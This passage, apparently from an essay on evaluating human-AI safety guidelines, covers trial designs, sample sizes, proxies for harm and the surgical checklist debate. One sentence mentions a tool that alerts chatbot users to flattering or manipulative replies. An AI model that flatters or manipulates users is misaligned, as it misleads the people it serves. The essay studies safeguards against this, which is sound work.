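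Seven or even twelve million sessions is not many for a popular chatbot. Measuring harm is harder, because most of it happens after the user closes the app, where the company can't see it. If the company learnt of only one harm in ten, equally often in both groups, it would need about ten times as many sessions. If the new interface also made people more likely to report harm, even a huge trial would give the wrong answer.

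Most studies of interface safety are far smaller. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that alerts chatbot users to overconfident, flattering or manipulative replies, in a field study with 45 people. A study of that size can be enough to learn whether people notice the alerts and find them useful. But if each person had 100 conversations, and 1 in 10,000 conversations led to harm, the study would probably include no cases of harm.

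### Five designs and the links they test

A guideline can fail at any step between publication and harm, and no design is good at testing all of them.

| Design | What it tests | Main threat | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise interface versions in a live product | Whether the design changes behaviour, and harm if someone records it | The company updates the model during the study | Fix the model version, or update both groups together |
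| Plant known errors | Whether people notice mistakes | Planted errors differ from real ones | Copy past errors and plant few of them |
| Randomise clinics or firms, all at once or in stages | Whether the design changes behaviour and harm | Staff in different groups learn from each other | Randomise whole sites |
| Randomise design teams to training in the guidelines | Whether designers adopt the advice and products follow it | Teams share the advice | Randomise whole companies or divisions |
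| Compare places or vehicles before and after a law or recall | The whole chain at once | Other changes at the same time, and selective adoption | Use a comparison group and staggered dates |

Software companies routinely run randomised experiments on live products. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes how the makers of Khanmigo, an AI tutor for schoolchildren, send a share of its traffic to each version of a feature. They usually randomise by conversation, so the same pupil may get version A in one conversation and version B in the next. This gives them more data and works well for comparing the quality of single replies.

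Showing each user a warning in half of their conversations is a poor way to test it, because people remember warnings. Suppose that users who never see a warning catch 30% of a chatbot's errors. If seeing it in half of their conversations teaches them to check every answer, they might catch 50% whether or not the warning is present. The experiment would then show no effect, even though the warning had caused the increase. Alert fatigue can cause the opposite mistake. People tire of the warning more slowly than they would if it appeared in every conversation, so the experiment overstates its benefit.

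Assigning each user to one version for the whole study avoids this problem but doesn't show how the effect develops. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice examined how people's behaviour changes with use. They split the total effect into an immediate effect, when someone first gets the tool, and a habituation effect, which is the difference between a regular user and a first-time one. Suppose a warning raises the share of errors caught from 30% to 50% when users first see it, but regular users catch only 35%. A one-day experiment would measure only the immediate effect of 20 points and miss the habituation effect of −15, which reduces the total to 5.

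In the proposed design, some people use the tool throughout, some never use it, and the rest start or stop at staggered dates. On any given day, researchers can compare new users with regular ones. They can also compare people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it, which shows whether using it taught them something or made them worse at working alone. However, this design may need more people to measure the total effect equally well.

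Model updates are a more practical problem. The Kenyan trial used one release of GPT-4o with fixed instructions throughout, but a chatbot company is unlikely to freeze its main product for a year. If the company updates both groups at the same time, the comparison stays fair, though the result is an average over several models. If the newer models make fewer mistakes, there will be fewer harms to count, and the trial will have to run longer.

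Researchers also have to check that people use the version they were given. In Kenya, a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult. In a trial of a public chatbot, people whose version lacks a safeguard may use a rival's product that has it.

**Planted errors.** By the same formula, showing that a new display raises the share of errors caught from 40% to 50% takes about 385 planted errors per group, before allowing for differences between reviewers. But if a system is wrong 1% of the time and an organisation plants errors in another 1% of outputs, reviewers meet twice as many errors as usual, which may make them more alert. Planting errors at two different rates would show how large this effect is. The software must also remove each planted error before anyone acts on it. Even a well-run test doesn't measure harm, because reviewers might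 catch trivial errors and miss fatal ones.

Many systems serve a whole workplace, so researchers can't always limit them to chosen individuals. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends randomising groups, such as schools or hospitals, in such cases. This also reduces spillover between the arms of a trial. Clinicians in the two arms of the Kenyan trial worked in the same buildings and could talk about their cases, which may have made the arms more alike.

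However, preventing spillover requires many more patients. That trial had 16 clinics in total. If it had randomised whole clinics with 600 patients each, and the correlation within a clinic were also 0.01, it would have needed about 121,000 patients from some 200 clinics in each group to detect a 20% reduction.

In a *stepped-wedge trial*, every site eventually gets the new interface, on a date drawn by lot. This makes it easier to recruit hospitals that would refuse to join if they might never get it. Because more sites have the new interface as time passes, anything else that improves over the same months will look like a benefit of the interface. Researchers therefore need to compare, on the same dates, sites that have switched with sites that haven't.

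Researchers could test whether publishing guidelines changes products by training randomly chosen design teams in them. Auditors who don't know which teams were trained would then inspect what each team builds. No such trial appears to exist. Teams that volunteer are probably keener than most, so the researchers should randomise only after teams have signed up, and shouldn't assume that reluctant teams would respond the same way. If 40% of untrained teams follow a particular rule and training raises this to 60%, the study needs about 94 teams per group. That is more than most companies have, but an industry body or a regulator could recruit them from many firms.

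Comparing injuries before and after a law or recall tests every step from the published text to its effect on injuries, but if injuries don't change, the comparison doesn't show which step failed. Other changes can distort the result, such as the separate safety updates that Tesla released around the time of its recall. NHTSA asked Tesla when each car received and installed the recall update. With those dates, analysts could compare cars with and without the update in the same week, though owners who install updates promptly may drive differently from those who don't.

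A carmaker could remove that doubt by randomly choosing which cars get an update first. Measuring the effect on crashes would require a long delay before the other cars got it. At the made-up rate used earlier, four crashes per 100 million Autopilot miles, those cars would have to drive almost 9 billion miles on Autopilot to reach 350 crashes. A delay of a few weeks could still show whether the update changed how long drivers look away from the road.

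Chatbot laws in New York and California require companies to show users reminders. If companies find it simpler to show them everywhere, researchers will have no state without the reminders to use for comparison.

### When can a proxy stand in for harm?

Few organisations can run trials with millions of sessions, so most future evidence will come from proxies for harm. A proxy is trustworthy if changes in it have predicted changes in harm across several studies. Four hypothetical trials of different alert designs show what evidence for a trustworthy proxy would look like.

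| Trial | Missed alerts | User satisfaction | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Down 5% | Up 20% | Down 2% |
| B | Down 15% | Down 10% | Down 6% |
| C | Down 30% | Up 15% | Down 13% |
| D | Down 40% | No change | Down 17% |

Injuries fell by about 4% for every 10% drop in missed alerts, so a fifth trial that measured only missed alerts would give a reasonable forecast of injuries, while measuring satisfaction would not help predict them.

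A correlation among the people in one study is much weaker evidence. Drivers who answer alerts quickly may crash less because they are careful, and an alert that makes careless drivers answer just as quickly may not make them careful. For example, some drivers learnt to silence Tesla's warnings while looking away from the road more. Once people or companies have a reason to improve a proxy directly, researchers need to check that it still predicts harm.

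In maternity care, a promising proxy measure improved without a detectable drop in deaths. *The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices*, a meta-analysis, combines data from India, Indonesia and Pakistan. With the checklist, birth attendants' adherence to recommended practices was 24 percentage points higher, but mortality did not detectably differ among more than 160,000 pairs of mothers and newborns. Stillbirths were less common where observers saw staff using the checklist, but those wards may have been better run in other ways.

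Choosing a proxy because it is easy to collect is a common mistake. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* points out that researchers often use whatever a digital platform already records, such as how much patients engage with health messages. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI may also inflate scores by producing fluent or wordy text, which is a particular danger for studies that rate clinicians' notes.

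Validating a proxy requires the large trials that proxies are supposed to replace, so it makes sense to start with fairly common harms, such as minor collisions, small frauds or failed treatments. A few such trials could then support many cheaper ones that use the proxy. However, a proxy that works for pop-ups in clinics may fail for break reminders in chatbots.

### The surgical checklist

Surgeons have already argued at length about whether cheap, sensible safety advice saves lives. In 2008 the World Health Organization published guidelines on safe surgery, and a research team condensed them into a 19-item checklist. Staff pause before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, allergies and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

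*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals around the world, with 3,733 patients before its introduction and 3,955 after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Hospitals and governments adopted the checklist quickly.

Ontario's health ministry then required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before adoption with three months after in 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not statistically significant, and complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

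One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams didn't really use the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Atul Gawande, a surgeon on the original team, replied that such reports are unreliable. He cited British research in which hospitals reported near-universal adoption, while observers saw staff follow the critical elements in only 9% of cases. He also thought three months was too soon to look.

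Lucian Leape, who wrote the journal's editorial on the Ontario study, argues in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015) that the checklist is a tool for getting a team to share responsibility, and that this takes training and support. Each of the eight original hospitals had a local leader, management's backing and a visit from the researchers. In Ontario, 97 hospitals reported some kind of educational programme, but the province didn't require team training.

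Another explanation is that the first study exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and staff who knew researchers were watching may have worked more carefully. The checklist may also help less where care is already good. In the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could easily be chance, while in the four in poorer countries they fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In a reply to critics, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues add that many items on the list had been standard practice in North America for years. They also note that staff tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, so a study that counts only patients with a completed checklist leaves out many of the patients most likely to die.

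The two sides also disagreed about sample size. Urbach and colleagues wrote that low statistical power could not explain why they didn't find the large effects reported in earlier studies, while Gawande called the study underpowered. The formula above suggests that both were right. Detecting a halving of deaths would have taken about 6,600 operations in each period, and Ontario had over 100,000. But confirming the drop Ontario recorded would have taken about 294,000. If that drop was real, it amounted to about 64 deaths avoided in three months. The study is good evidence against a halving of deaths, but it can't rule out a smaller, worthwhile benefit.

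Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues later ran a randomised trial, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, which introduced the checklist in random order to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this change was not statistically significant. The 11.5% covers only operations in which staff completed the whole checklist, so the objection about emergencies applies to it. When Haugen and colleagues included every operation after the rollout, complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points. The trial is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, though five specialties are very few units to randomise.

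Programmes with more support have reported larger effects on deaths than Ontario's. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* cites a 22% reduction in South Carolina, and *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* cites a 36.6% reduction in Scotland. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so other parts of the programme may have caused some of the reduction.

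The checklist was more specific than most human-AI guidelines, and researchers had linked it to fewer deaths before governments required it. Even so, it may have achieved little where hospitals had to report using it but got limited help. A rule that requires companies to display warnings or appoint a human overseer could also achieve little if regulators check only that the warning or overseer exists. Trials of such rules would need observers or software logs to record what people actually do.

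The other practical lesson is to run the trial before the intervention becomes mandatory. Haugen and colleagues note that some countries could no longer run a randomised trial because the checklist had become national policy. The EU's human oversight rules for high-risk AI don't apply yet, so organisations could still introduce different forms of oversight in random order.

### Who has the data

AI companies know which version each person used, what warnings appeared and how much people used the product. Hospitals, police forces, insurers and banks know who came to harm. Hardly anyone has both kinds of data. NHTSA could demand both from Tesla because it is a regulator, but a university researcher can't.

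Randomisation makes privacy easier to protect because researchers can compare the groups without reading anyone's conversations or knowing who was harmed. A trusted body, such as a national statistics office, could match a list of consenting users and their assigned groups to hospital or death records, then return only the totals for each group. The researchers would also need data on how much each group used the system, a description of both interfaces, a log of model updates, and a contract that lets them publish whatever they find.

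The Kenyan trial is a reasonable model for sharing data. Its researchers promise to deposit the de-identified notes, the AI's advice and the patients' outcomes in a public repository within a year of publication, though full patient records will stay private. Other teams can also request a working copy of the software for a $700 set-up fee and up to $500 a month. A large chatbot company would have more to lose from bad results than a chain of clinics, so regulators may have to make access a condition of selling high-risk products.

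### Is it ethical to withhold a safeguard?

Randomising a safeguard means some people go without it, and if it works, some of those people will be harmed. This is a strong objection to withholding a crisis line's number from someone in danger. Researchers can still learn a lot by showing the number to everyone and randomising the wording beside it, its position or whether one tap starts the call.

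The objection to withholding a measure from one group is much weaker when informed people disagree about whether the measure helps at all. They disagree about reminders that a companion chatbot isn't human, so the group without the reminders isn't clearly worse off. Companies also change their warnings for all users at once without asking anyone. That exposes more people to an unproven design than a trial would, and makes its effects harder to detect.

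Haugen and colleagues chose a staggered rollout partly because they expected the checklist to do more good than harm, and a staggered rollout only delays the benefit. The design suits measures that a company or hospital can't introduce everywhere at once anyway. The people who wait longest still bear a risk, so the rollout should be no slower than the study needs.

The consent a study needs depends on what is at stake. Patients in Kenya gave written consent and were told that their clinician might have help from AI. In Norway, an ethics committee decided that the checklist trial didn't need patients' consent because it used anonymised routine data to improve a service. Telling chatbot users exactly which warning is being tested could change how they respond to it. A company can instead ask users in advance whether they are willing to take part in safety research, and leave out those who refuse.

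Independent monitoring can limit the damage if a design turns out to be harmful. The Kenyan trial had a safety board that reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping. *Beyond ATE* (2025) discusses adaptive experiments, which can move participants towards the better version as results come in. These safeguards protect participants less when harms are rare. A tenth of the way through the chatbot trial described above, there would be about 35 harms in one group and 28 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. Reviewers would therefore have to examine individual cases as they arise for signs that the interface contributed to the harm.
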